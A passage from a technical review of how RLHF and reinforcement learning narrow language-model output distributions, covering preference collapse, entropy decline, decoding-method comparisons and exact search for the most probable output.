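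The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the reference model gave A only 10% and B 90%, A would end up with 14% at $\beta = 1$ and 86% at $\beta = 0.1$, even though raters still prefer A 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore argue that RLHF passes on the reference model's biases even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which minority preferences practically disappear.

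These figures describe the end point of perfect training, and real models probably stay well short of it. Developers can stop training early, as Xiao and colleagues think OpenAI does, and a neural network can't represent every distribution exactly. The formula shows which way training pushes the model, and that the push is strong even when raters are almost evenly split.

### Why maximum likelihood keeps both answers

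Maximum likelihood training does not tend to concentrate probability on fewer outputs. If half the training texts continue with A and half with B, the average loss is lowest, at 0.69 nats, when the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Cutting B to 1% raises the loss to 2.31, and cutting it to zero makes the loss infinite because the model then rules out text that occurs in the data. The loss is averaged over the training data, so every continuation in the data counts, however unpopular.

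The RLHF objective instead averages over the model's own outputs, so answer B contributes nothing to the average once the model stops giving it. In the 60% example, dropping B completely gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, which is a penalty of only 0.07 at $\beta = 0.1$. The average reward rises by half the reward gap, or 0.20. The objective is therefore higher without B, even though 40% of raters prefer it.

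Without the penalty, nothing in the objective leads the model to keep any probability on B. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a 51% to 49% split, where maximising the reward alone leads the model to give only the majority answer. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that even when several responses share the highest reward, putting all the probability on one of them is as good a solution as spreading it over all of them.

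With the penalty, there is a single optimal distribution even when outputs tie on reward, but it may still concentrate probability on a few of them. If A and B earn the same reward, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ cancel, and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. A correct answer that started out a hundred times rarer than another will remain a hundred times rarer. This matters for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, where every correct answer typically gets the same reward.

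*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the result is worse in practice. With a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, training at a small $\beta$ would ideally remove the invalid outputs and keep the valid ones in their original proportions. A model that writes one token at a time may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily learn to write the same valid output every time. That also earns nearly the full reward, so training tends towards it. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a measured rate.

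Researchers often explain the difference between maximum likelihood training and RLHF by the direction of the KL divergence each minimises. Maximum likelihood minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which is large if the model misses any part of the data. RLHF minimises the divergence from the model to its target $\pi^*$, which is small if the model stays within part of the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes this view, and notes that minimising the first kind of divergence in RLHF would require samples from $\pi^*$, which are not available.

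But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target is already concentrated, so a model that matched it perfectly would still have lost most of its variety. They show that with a small $\beta$ or equal rewards, both directions of the divergence tend to define concentrated targets. The worked example supports their argument because the 98% came from the exact optimum rather than from an imperfect search for it.

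### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. The mathematics favours the second explanation, because a larger $\beta$ always keeps the model closer to the reference, and without any penalty the optimal model can put all its probability on a single response. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical analysis of planning tasks. It finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, which preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

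*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every response the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. That probability can still be very small. In the 80% example at $\beta = 0.1$, the minority answer gets a probability of one in a million.

Slocum and colleagues have a better case if we read their complaint as being about the form of the penalty. It consists of two parts:

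$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's responses, so this part rewards variety. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the model gives responses that are improbable under the reference model, so that part keeps the model close to its starting point. Because $\beta$ controls both parts, a developer who lowers it to let the model improve on the reference model also lowers the reward for variety.

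Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight $\alpha$. The optimum for two outcomes is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an answer preferred 60% of the time gets 60% of the outputs if the reference model gives both answers equal probability, and still gets 55% if the reference model gives it only 10%. But in their experiments, the method worked best at settings between ordinary preference training and exact proportions. One reason may be that disagreement between raters is partly noise. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the dataset used for the experiments, and if much of that is error, giving extra weight to the majority improves the model.

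### Learning from the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning also changes which texts the model learns from. In maximum likelihood training, the model makes every prediction from preceding human text, which Welleck and colleagues criticized in work on early models. The loss never includes loops that arise when the model continues its own output, so the training can't correct them directly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete responses, and the reward applies to those responses.

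Leaving out the KL penalty, the training follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y)\big],$$

where the advantage $A(y)$ measures how much better a response scored than expected. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and one of them falls into a loop. If the sound answers each score 0.8 and the looping one scores 0, the average is 0.6. The sound answers then have an advantage of 0.2 each, and the looping one has −0.6. The update pushes down the probability of the looping answer as a whole, including the early tokens that led into the loop.

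Preference training discourages only loops that occur in training and that the reward model scores badly. If training responses stop after a few hundred tokens, the model gets no feedback on loops that begin later, such as those Kwon and Zou found after thousands of characters. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, so it can directly lower the probability of a loop only if a rejected response contains one.

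Reinforcement learning narrows the model's outputs. Tomihari (2026) points out in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* that the responses come from the model itself, so a positive reward mostly strengthens what the model already tended to write. When training rewards a token in one context, part of the update also raises that token's probability in other contexts, because the model represents different contexts similarly. The model turns each context into a vector before it predicts the next token, and the average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (1 would mean that they all pointed the same way).

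To test this, Tomihari instruction-tuned Pythia-2.8B and then trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The entropy of the response's first token fell steadily over the training epochs. After one epoch, it averaged 1.52 when the model was trained on high-reward prompts and 2.44 when it was trained on low-reward prompts. This fits the theory, but values varied widely within each group, and the answers to one set of prompts may have been more predictable from the start.

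Part of the gain in reward also came from this narrowing. Tomihari sampled several responses per prompt, kept the best one, and found that the GRPO model's lead over the instruction-tuned model shrank as the number of responses grew. The instruction-tuned model could evidently already produce many of the good responses, but did so less often.

### Measuring the concentration

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much narrower the outputs of post-trained models are, using the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 2 means there are effectively 1,024 ways to write the next ten tokens, while a factor of 1.2 means there are about six.

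The branching factor was estimated from 50 sampled responses per prompt, at temperature 1.0 with top-p sampling at $p = 0.9$. The main comparison was between base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on multiple-choice questions, news writing, stories, text with forbidden words, and prompts made of random characters. The base models typically had a branching factor two to five times as high as the chat models. The gap was widest at the start of the response, where the branching factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its chat version. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

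The gap depends on the task and the sampling settings. On science and mathematics questions at temperature 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its chat version. Lowering the temperature already removes most of the alternatives, and a worked solution may have few sensible continuations.

In both base and chat models, the branching factor usually fell further as the response went on, and it also fell when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped at that point and then fell again, in both kinds of model. They conclude that the decline comes from the model conditioning on its own output, and that post-training sets the level of the branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

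A low branching factor is not a sign of good text, because a model stuck in a loop also has a branching factor close to 1. Quality depends on which outputs the remaining probability is on, and preference training at least moves it towards those that raters like. With few plausible alternatives, the choice of decoding method also makes less difference.

### A few chat-style words are enough

The predictable continuations that chat models produce may already exist in the base model. The optimum of the RLHF objective suggests this because it rescales the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under that model keeps zero probability. Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly teaches the model to begin in a certain style, for example with "Sure", and that a predictable answer follows from that opening.

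One test used a method called nudging. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but whenever its top choice for the next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most interventions came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly after them. The small model is less capable than the large one, so it probably helped by setting the style of the answer rather than by adding knowledge.

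This is good evidence that a base model can produce chat-like, predictable text without any change to its parameters, but weaker evidence that post-training does nothing more. The small model supplied tokens exactly where the base model was least certain, so some of the drop in branching factor may come from removing the points where many next tokens were plausible. The branching factor also tends to fall over a response without any nudging.

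### Which training stage lowers entropy

Instruction tuning concentrates probability because its data are much more uniform than a web corpus, and its maximum likelihood objective trains the model to match the variety in the data. After a question, a base model spreads probability over many kinds of text, while an instruction-tuned model concentrates it on answers, usually in a familiar style.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured the effect after each training stage in four models. They instruction-tuned each model on the preferred responses in a public set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. They then trained one copy of the tuned model with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Finally, they gave the models prompts from a test of toxic language and computed each model's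 perplexity on its own responses. Lower perplexity means more predictable output.

| Model | Base | Instruction tuning | Then PPO | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
| Llama-7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 |

Every stage made every model more predictable, but the total fall in unpredictability was modest, at 5% to 13%. Instruction tuning accounts for more than 80% of that fall in Pythia-1.4B but only about 40% in Pythia-2.8B. The researchers generated responses of at most 50 tokens, using a temperature of 0.5 and a beam search of width 7. These sampling and search settings favour probable text in any model, so they may hide some of the difference. The researchers also used different learning rates for different models, so the share of each stage partly reflects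 how hard they trained the model at that stage.

Yang and colleagues found larger changes in story writing, but the stage with the larger effect again differed between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, instruction tuning lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In models from the open-source RLHFlow project, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and PPO and DPO each lowered it further, to 2.17. Iterative DPO, which collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs, lowered it less than PPO or DPO did.

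*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared responses to open-ended questions at successive training stages of two newer model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The responses were already strikingly similar to one another after instruction tuning alone. The comparison measured similarity rather than entropy, but it also suggests that preference training is not the main cause in every model.

The derivation, in which preference training could turn a 60% preference into 98% of the outputs, concerns whole responses, while the branching factor is an average per token. This partly explains why the fall from 2.35 to 2.17 looks small by comparison. Over a 200-token response, that fall divides the effective number of responses by $(2.35/2.17)^{200}$, or about eight million, though an enormous number still rem ​ain. Instruction tuning had the larger effect in that case, but preference training also ruled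 out most of the responses that were left.

### Entropy during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which developers use to train reasoning models, can push entropy much lower. Some of this training omits the KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), so nothing in the objective rewards the model for keeping alternative solutions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has no KL penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also leaves it out, because its practical effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful.

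In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven openly available models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms, always without a KL penalty, and tracked the models' entropy. Entropy dropped almost immediately and kept falling towards zero, while performance on validation tasks rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

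They found that a simple curve fits the relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Since $e^H$ is the branching factor, this means that performance rises in a straight line as the branching factor falls. The branching factor can't fall below 1, so the curve predicts a ceiling of $b - a$. Once entropy has run out, the model writes nearly the same solution every time and has nothing new to learn from. The fit is a description of these training runs, and it does not show that lower entropy causes better performance.

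*PEAR* (2025) summarises a finding by Cui and colleagues that explains the fall: updates to tokens with both a high probability and a high advantage reduce entropy. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the common token appears in a successful answer and training raises its probability to 0.95, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20 nats. If the rare token appears in a successful answer and its probability rises to 0.2, entropy increases to 0.50 nats. But the model samples the common token nine times as often, so if both are equally likely to lead to a successful answer, most rewarded updates favour the common token and reduce entropy.

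*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of the fall in entropy. It also finds that the fall depends on how varied the training data is, whether the model learns from outputs from an older version of itself, and the clipping threshold, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. This limit favours tokens that are already common. If it is 20%, for example, a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

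Researchers still disagree about how to predict and control the fall in entropy, though not about whether it occurs. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* argues that an unreasonable assumption distorts Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead derive an approximate formula for GRPO from the effect of changing a single token's score.

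Entropy can also rise too much. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes this failure, called entropy explosion, in which the model's choices become so random that it can no longer learn which of them led to success. Raising the upper clipping limit, a common remedy for low entropy, prevented entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports both failures in successive versions of one search agent. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps (in nats, a drop in the branching factor from about 1.21 to 1.07), and the agent stopped exploring. In a later version, entropy rose too much.

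Preventing entropy collapse can improve results as well as variety. Cui and colleagues developed two methods that limit the training updates that cause the collapse. *Recipe*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, reports that their approach beat ordinary GRPO by 2.0% on average with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. So at least some of the concentration in reasoning models is a by-product of the training method and isn't necessary for good performance.

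## Why greedy decoding gives acceptable text from chat models

If a chat model has few plausible next tokens at each step, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, should change its text less than it would change a base model's. Comparisons of decoding methods suggest this is true. Greedy decoding made GPT-2 loop in nearly three quarters of its texts, but it usually produces acceptable answers with chat models. These answers are often better than sampled ones in mathematics and programming, though sampling still tends to work better for open-ended writing.

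### Fourteen decoding methods on Llama 2

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 decoding methods on Llama-2-7B and its chat version. Eight are deterministic: greedy decoding, two forms of beam search, and five newer methods designed to reduce degeneration. The other six, which include temperature, top-k and top-p sampling, sample at random. For open-ended writing, the models continued openings from Wikinews articles, Wikipedia articles (the Wikitext dataset) and books, with 500 openings from each source.

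Shi and colleagues scored the continuations with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. MAUVE groups similar texts and compares the share of each collection that falls into each group. The best possible score is 100. The sampling columns show the lowest and highest scores among the six sampling methods.

| Source of the openings | Base, greedy | Base, sampling | Chat, greedy | Chat, sampling |
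|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikinews | 40.10 | 95.19–98.51 | 58.34 | 70.02–83.84 |
| Wikitext | 23.47 | 93.18–96.67 | 77.69 | 80.45–89.77 |
| Books | 13.10 | 90.62–95.99 | 80.65 | 89.95–96.55 |

Greedy decoding did much better with the chat model than with the base model, but it still scored below every sampling method on all three datasets. It trailed the best sampling method by 58 to 83 points in the base model and by 12 to 26 points in the chat model. On Wikinews and Wikitext, the gap narrowed partly because sampling did worse with the chat model. The prompts also differed, since the base model received only the opening, while the chat model received an instruction to continue it.

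The remaining gap may be smaller than it looks, because Shi and colleagues reported the best of several settings for each sampling method on each dataset, while greedy decoding has no settings to adjust. MAUVE scores can also vary erratically. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Wikinews, they ranged from 37.08 to 76.55 across the sampling methods, and greedy decoding scored 54.13.

Repetition does not seem to explain the remaining gap. Shi and colleagues also computed a diversity score from repeated n-grams, with higher scores meaning less repetition. On Wikinews, greedy decoding scored 1.8 with the base model and 87.7 with the chat model, while the six sampling methods scored 87.2 to 89.1 with the chat model. The chat model's greedy text still scored at least 11 points lower on MAUVE than its sampled text. MAUVE compares whole collections of text, so the greedy texts may have scored lower because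 they covered a narrower range of styles and content than human writing does, even if each of them read well.

Increasing model size alone did not solve the problem. On Wikinews, greedy decoding scored 62.02 with the 13-billion-parameter base model and 42.44 with the 70-billion-parameter one, while both chat versions scored about 77. Tuning also raised greedy scores in all six other model families tested, from 46.49 to 54.13 in Llama-3-8B and from 10.49 to 90.11 in CodeLlama-7B. Vicuna, a version of Llama-2-7B with instruction tuning but no RLHF, scored 84.63, so preference training is not necessary for a large improvement.

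The gap between greedy decoding and sampling nearly disappeared on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 user instructions that is closer to ordinary chat use than continuing a news article. Greedy answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat beat those of an older OpenAI model 76.40% of the time, while sampled answers did so 75.53% to 79.38% of the time, depending on the method.

On tasks with correct answers, where greedy decoding had been better than sampling, the difference also shrank. With the base model, greedy decoding solved 17.80% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and sampling solved 7.80% to 17.20%. With the chat model, greedy decoding solved 17.20% and sampling solved 16.00% to 20.00%. Post-training made the choice of decoding method less important, whichever kind of method had been better before.

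### Greedy decoding against sampling on benchmarks

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang et al., 2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1.0, using seven chat models and seven benchmarks. The sampling scores are averages over 16 to 128 runs. Each cell below gives the greedy score first and the average sampling score second.

| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
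|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |

Greedy decoding did better on most benchmarks, especially in programming, where one unlikely token can break an otherwise correct answer. The main exception was AlpacaEval, where sampling scored higher in six of the seven models, by at most 2.4 points. Song and colleagues suggest that sampling does better there because the requests are simpler and more open-ended. But on the creative tasks of WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, the two methods scored almost the same in two models, and in Qwen2-7B-Instruct greedy decoding scored 39.6 against 31.4 for sampling. Sampling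 therefore does not always score higher on creative writing, at least when a language model judges each answer separately, so that similarity between answers doesn't affect the scores.

Sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1.0 is also a weak comparison for greedy decoding, because it keeps the improbable tokens that top-p or a lower temperature would suppress. Sampling can compensate for errors if the model answers several times. When Shi and colleagues took the majority answer from 20 samples, Llama-2-7B-Chat solved about 36% to 38% of GSM8K problems, compared with 28.81% for the best deterministic method.

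Greedy decoding can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, a boy's parents pay $60 for ten karate classes and want the cost to stay at or below $10 per class attended. He has to attend six classes, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B-Instruct got this right with greedy decoding but wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Song and colleagues present this as a success for greedy decoding, but the greedy answer confuses dollars with classes. It calculates a price of $6 per class, then subtracts the 6 from 10 to get four missed classes.

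Answer lengths suggest that greedy loops were rare in these tests. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the average greedy answer was between 13% shorter and 5% longer than the average sampled one, depending on the model. The greedy averages should have been much higher if many answers had looped until they reached the length limit, and much lower if many had been empty.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

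Newer chat models also give similar results with greedy decoding and sampling when the task has a definite answer. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) tested a system that combines five models, including hosted commercial ones, on a programming benchmark. The system solved 80.44% of the problems with greedy decoding and 79.30% with default sampling. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tested methods against sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, on models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families. With each model's recommended sampling settings, every average score was within four points of its greedy score. These results are for correct code and multiple-choice answers, so they are weak evidence of how well the text reads.

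The evidence on creative writing is less favourable. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 500 creative prompts with up to 300 tokens each. They left out temperature 0 because greedy decoding "degenerated visibly", but do not report how often. Answers at a temperature of 0.3 were competitive with those at 0.8. GPT-4o ranked the 0.8 answer first, alone or tied, for 293 prompts and the 0.3 answer for 217, and human raters judged the two temperatures almost equal. A little randomness may therefore be enough to avoid the worst of greedy decoding in this model. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) evidently find greedy creative writing usable, since *Min-k Sampling* uses greedy answers as the baseline for judging sampled ones.

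Greedy decoding can also fail badly without any repetition. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a model trained to search a code repository for the files that a programming task requires. On 450 test tasks, it found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with a single sample at temperature 0.9. The greedy rate was lower mainly because the model reported a result in only 21% of cases, compared with 72% with sampling. The results it did report with greedy decoding were slightly better than the sampled ones.

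A small imbalance in probability could cause such a failure. Suppose that at every step the model gives a probability of 0.6 to searching further and 0.4 to reporting what it has found. Under greedy decoding, the model will search until it runs out of steps, while under sampling it will report within five steps 92% of the time.

### How far greedy text can be from a typical sample

Shi and colleagues measured the average entropy of the next-token distribution while each model generated text by sampling from the full distribution. They do not state the unit, but if it is nats, the exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of next tokens, as with the branching factor.

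| Task | Entropy, base | Entropy, chat | Effective choices, base | Effective choices, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.05 | 0.27 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| MBPP | 1.21 | 0.39 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Wikinews | 2.37 | 0.52 | 10.7 | 1.7 |

These entropies limit how much more probable greedy text can be than an ordinary sample. Yang and colleagues show that in a long sample, the negative log-probability per token is close to the average entropy at the positions the sample passed through. A typical 200-token continuation of a Wikinews article therefore has a total negative log-probability of about 200 × 2.37 = 474 nats in the base model and 200 × 0.52 = 104 nats in the chat model. This total can't be negative, so a greedy text of the same length can be lower than a typical sample by at most these amounts. If the entropies are in bits, both limits shrink by the same factor, and the base model's is still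 more than four times as large.

In the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-2's greedy texts carried roughly 420 nats less than human text over 200 tokens. A shortfall that large is impossible in a chat model whose typical samples carry only 104 nats.

The actual shortfall can be much smaller than the limit. If ten next tokens are equally probable, the entropy is 2.30 nats, but the token that greedy decoding picks also has a surprisal of 2.30 nats, the same as a sampled token. High entropy is risky for greedy decoding because the text can then drift from contexts with many plausible next tokens to contexts with very few, such as the inside of a loop.

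Entropy also limits how often greedy decoding and sampling can disagree. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over the possible next tokens, and none of them has a lower $-\ln p$ than the most probable one. Therefore

$$H \ge -\ln p_{\max}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_{\max} \ge e^{-H}.$$

Because $e^{-H}$ is a convex function, the same lower bound holds for averages over many positions. In the chat model's Wikinews samples, the most probable token therefore had an average probability of at least $e^{-0.52}$, or 0.59. Sampling picks the same token as greedy decoding would at least 59% of the time, while the bound for the base model is only 9%. The sampled and greedy texts will still soon differ in wording, since a single different token changes everything that follows.

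If low entropy makes decoding methods more alike, changing the sampling settings should also affect chat models less than base models. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions by raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and sampling from the full distribution instead of using top-p at 0.9. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% in Llama-3-70B but only from 78.5% to 75.9% in its chat version. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it fell from 54.0% to 37.0% in the base model and from 63.0% to 50.5% in the chat version. This smaller chat model lost about a fifth of its accuracy, more than the change of under 10% that Yang and colleagues describe as typical for chat models.

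### Why a typical text is usually good enough

Greedy output that is close to a typical sample is good only if typical samples are good. A base model's samples resemble web text, with its variety and faults, but post-training teaches a chat model to produce useful answers in its typical samples. If greedy decoding produces text similar to those samples, that text will usually be of similar quality. Meister and colleagues' expected information hypothesis also suggests that text should read more naturally when its information content is near the model's entropy than when it is far below.

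But a loop is still possible under the limit of 104 nats. A looping text carries almost no information, nearly 104 nats less than a typical sample, which would make it about $10^{45}$ times as probable as the sample.

A text can also have a typical probability and be wrong. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45 as the first word of an answer, neither word is surprising, but greedy decoding always picks "yes". When "no" is correct, sampling gets it right in 45% of attempts.

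There is a more basic reason not to expect the most probable text to be the best. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that choosing the most probable text is the best strategy only if the aim is to match one exact text and all others count as equally wrong. By that standard, a good paraphrase of the right answer is worth no more than nonsense. Readers don't judge text that way, so when the most probable text is also good, that is a result of training rather than of the decoding rule.

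### Three explanations for the improvement

Shi and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the decoding method matters less for chat models: they concentrate probability on fewer tokens, they repeat themselves less (perhaps because instruction data contains little repetition), and they write in a more structured way. Chat models' answers may also be short enough to end before a loop can form. All of these could contribute, but they explain different things.

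Concentrated probability explains why greedy and sampled text become similar, but not why either is good. Lowering a base model's temperature to 0.1 greatly reduces its entropy and brings its samples close to its greedy text. But temperature never changes which token is most probable, so the greedy text stays the same, including any loops. Post-training must therefore also change which tokens are most probable.

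One could test how much the concentration itself matters by raising a chat model's entropy again without changing its training data, for example with the separate entropy reward that Slocum and colleagues propose. If greedy decoding still gave good text at an entropy close to the base model's, low entropy would not be necessary for good greedy text. If loops returned as entropy rose, that would be evidence that concentration helps prevent them.

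The training-data explanation has more direct support. Li and colleagues sharply reduced repetition under greedy decoding by fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, but not by fine-tuning on Wikipedia sentences in the same format. Vicuna's high score also fits this explanation, since Vicuna had no preference training. But instruction data differs from web text in ways other than repetition, so a decisive test would compare two instruction sets that differ only in how repetitive they are and lead to equally low entropy. If only the less repetitive set prevented loops, neither concentration nor early endings could explain the difference.

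It is less clear that structured writing prevents loops. Shi and colleagues mean answers such as a list of points with clear connecting words, which may well keep sampled text from drifting. But Chen and Wang found more loops in structured output than in prose, although their structured category also included tables, logs and data files.

Results for DoLa, a deterministic method tested by Shi and colleagues, give some support to the idea that chat models' answers end before they become repetitive. DoLa chooses tokens by comparing the predictions of the model's last layer with those of an earlier one. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, it often failed to end answers properly. Its diversity score on Wikinews was 47.2, compared with 87.7 for greedy decoding, and its MAUVE score on Wikitext was 38.76, compared with 77.69. The same chat model can thus produce much more repetitive text when it does not stop.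 But DoLa also affects word choice throughout the answer, so the failure to stop may not be the only cause.

A cleaner test would use greedy decoding, forbid the token that ends an answer, and measure repetition before and after the point where the model would have stopped. If loops appeared only after that point, stopping in time would explain much of the improvement. If the chat model reached the length at which the base model began to loop and still had not looped, something other than stopping in time would have to make it less prone to loops. Kwon and Zou found loops after thousands of characters, which suggests that the test should run well beyond the length of an ordinary answer.

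## Whether the most probable output is still a bad one

Chat models now produce acceptable text under greedy decoding, but their most probable outputs could still be bad, because greedy decoding can miss the most probable output (the mode), as it did in the toy model of weather sentences. Whether the more probable of a model's normal outputs tend to be better is a separate question, since they could be better even if the mode were terrible.

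Whether the most probable output is a bad one can also depend on which model we use to measure probability. A chat model and the base model it came from assign different probabilities to the same response, and they may rank responses differently.

### Exact search for the mode

A model has too many possible outputs to check them all, but a search can sometimes find the most probable one, the mode, without doing so. Making a text longer can't raise its probability. The search can therefore start with the empty output, where the model ends its answer immediately, and use its probability as a threshold. If that is 1 in 10,000, a partial text that is less probable can't lead to the mode, and the search can drop it together with all its continuations. At most 10,000 partial texts of any given length can be above the threshold, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. Whenever the search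 completes a more probable output, the threshold rises. When no partial texts remain, the most probable output found is the mode.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) used this kind of search on three versions of Meta's LLaMA-7B: the base model and two instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Guanaco. Neither tuned version had preference training. The prompts were 1,000 instructions from Dolly, a public set of requests and answers, and the base model received them in Alpaca's instruction format.

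| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Average probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 70.7% | 1 in 9,100 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

The averages are geometric means over the prompts. Instruction tuning made empty modes much rarer but did not eliminate them. Users would hardly ever see an empty answer, because sampling produces one only at about the rate in the last column, and greedy decoding produces one only if ending the answer is the most probable first step.

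An empty output with a probability of 1 in 400,000 can be the most probable output. Suppose a model writes a good answer of 100 tokens and gives each token a probability of 0.85. The whole answer has a probability of $0.85^{100}$, or about 1 in 11 million, so it is nearly 30 times less probable than the empty output. Greedy decoding would still write the good answer, because each of its tokens is the most probable one at that step.

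Some modes were bad in other ways. For 46 prompts, Alpaca's mode was "nooutput", probably a placeholder from its training data, so at least 20.6% of its modes were useless. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt. Its most probable answer to "How should I learn guitar?" was "guitar". The base model's mode often repeated the whole prompt, such as a long message telling children to keep the cats away from a new puppy.

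The faults that Yoshida and colleagues describe do not include repetition loops. One reason may be that the mode has to be a complete output, which rules out a loop that never ends, and a model deep in a loop gives a very low probability to ending it.

Many of the non-empty modes were good, such as Alpaca's correct explanation that "goose" is singular and "geese" plural. Others were fluent but false, like Guanaco's answer that the band Daft Punk was still together. That is a factual error rather than degeneration, and a sampled answer could just as easily contain it.

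### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode if its training data contains a little noise of the wrong kind, so a useless mode doesn't prove that something is wrong with the model.

Suppose a prompt has $N$ good outputs, all equally likely. In a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples, one of $M$ bad outputs, again all equally likely, takes the place of the good one. A perfect model then gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad output $\varepsilon/M$. The mode is good only if

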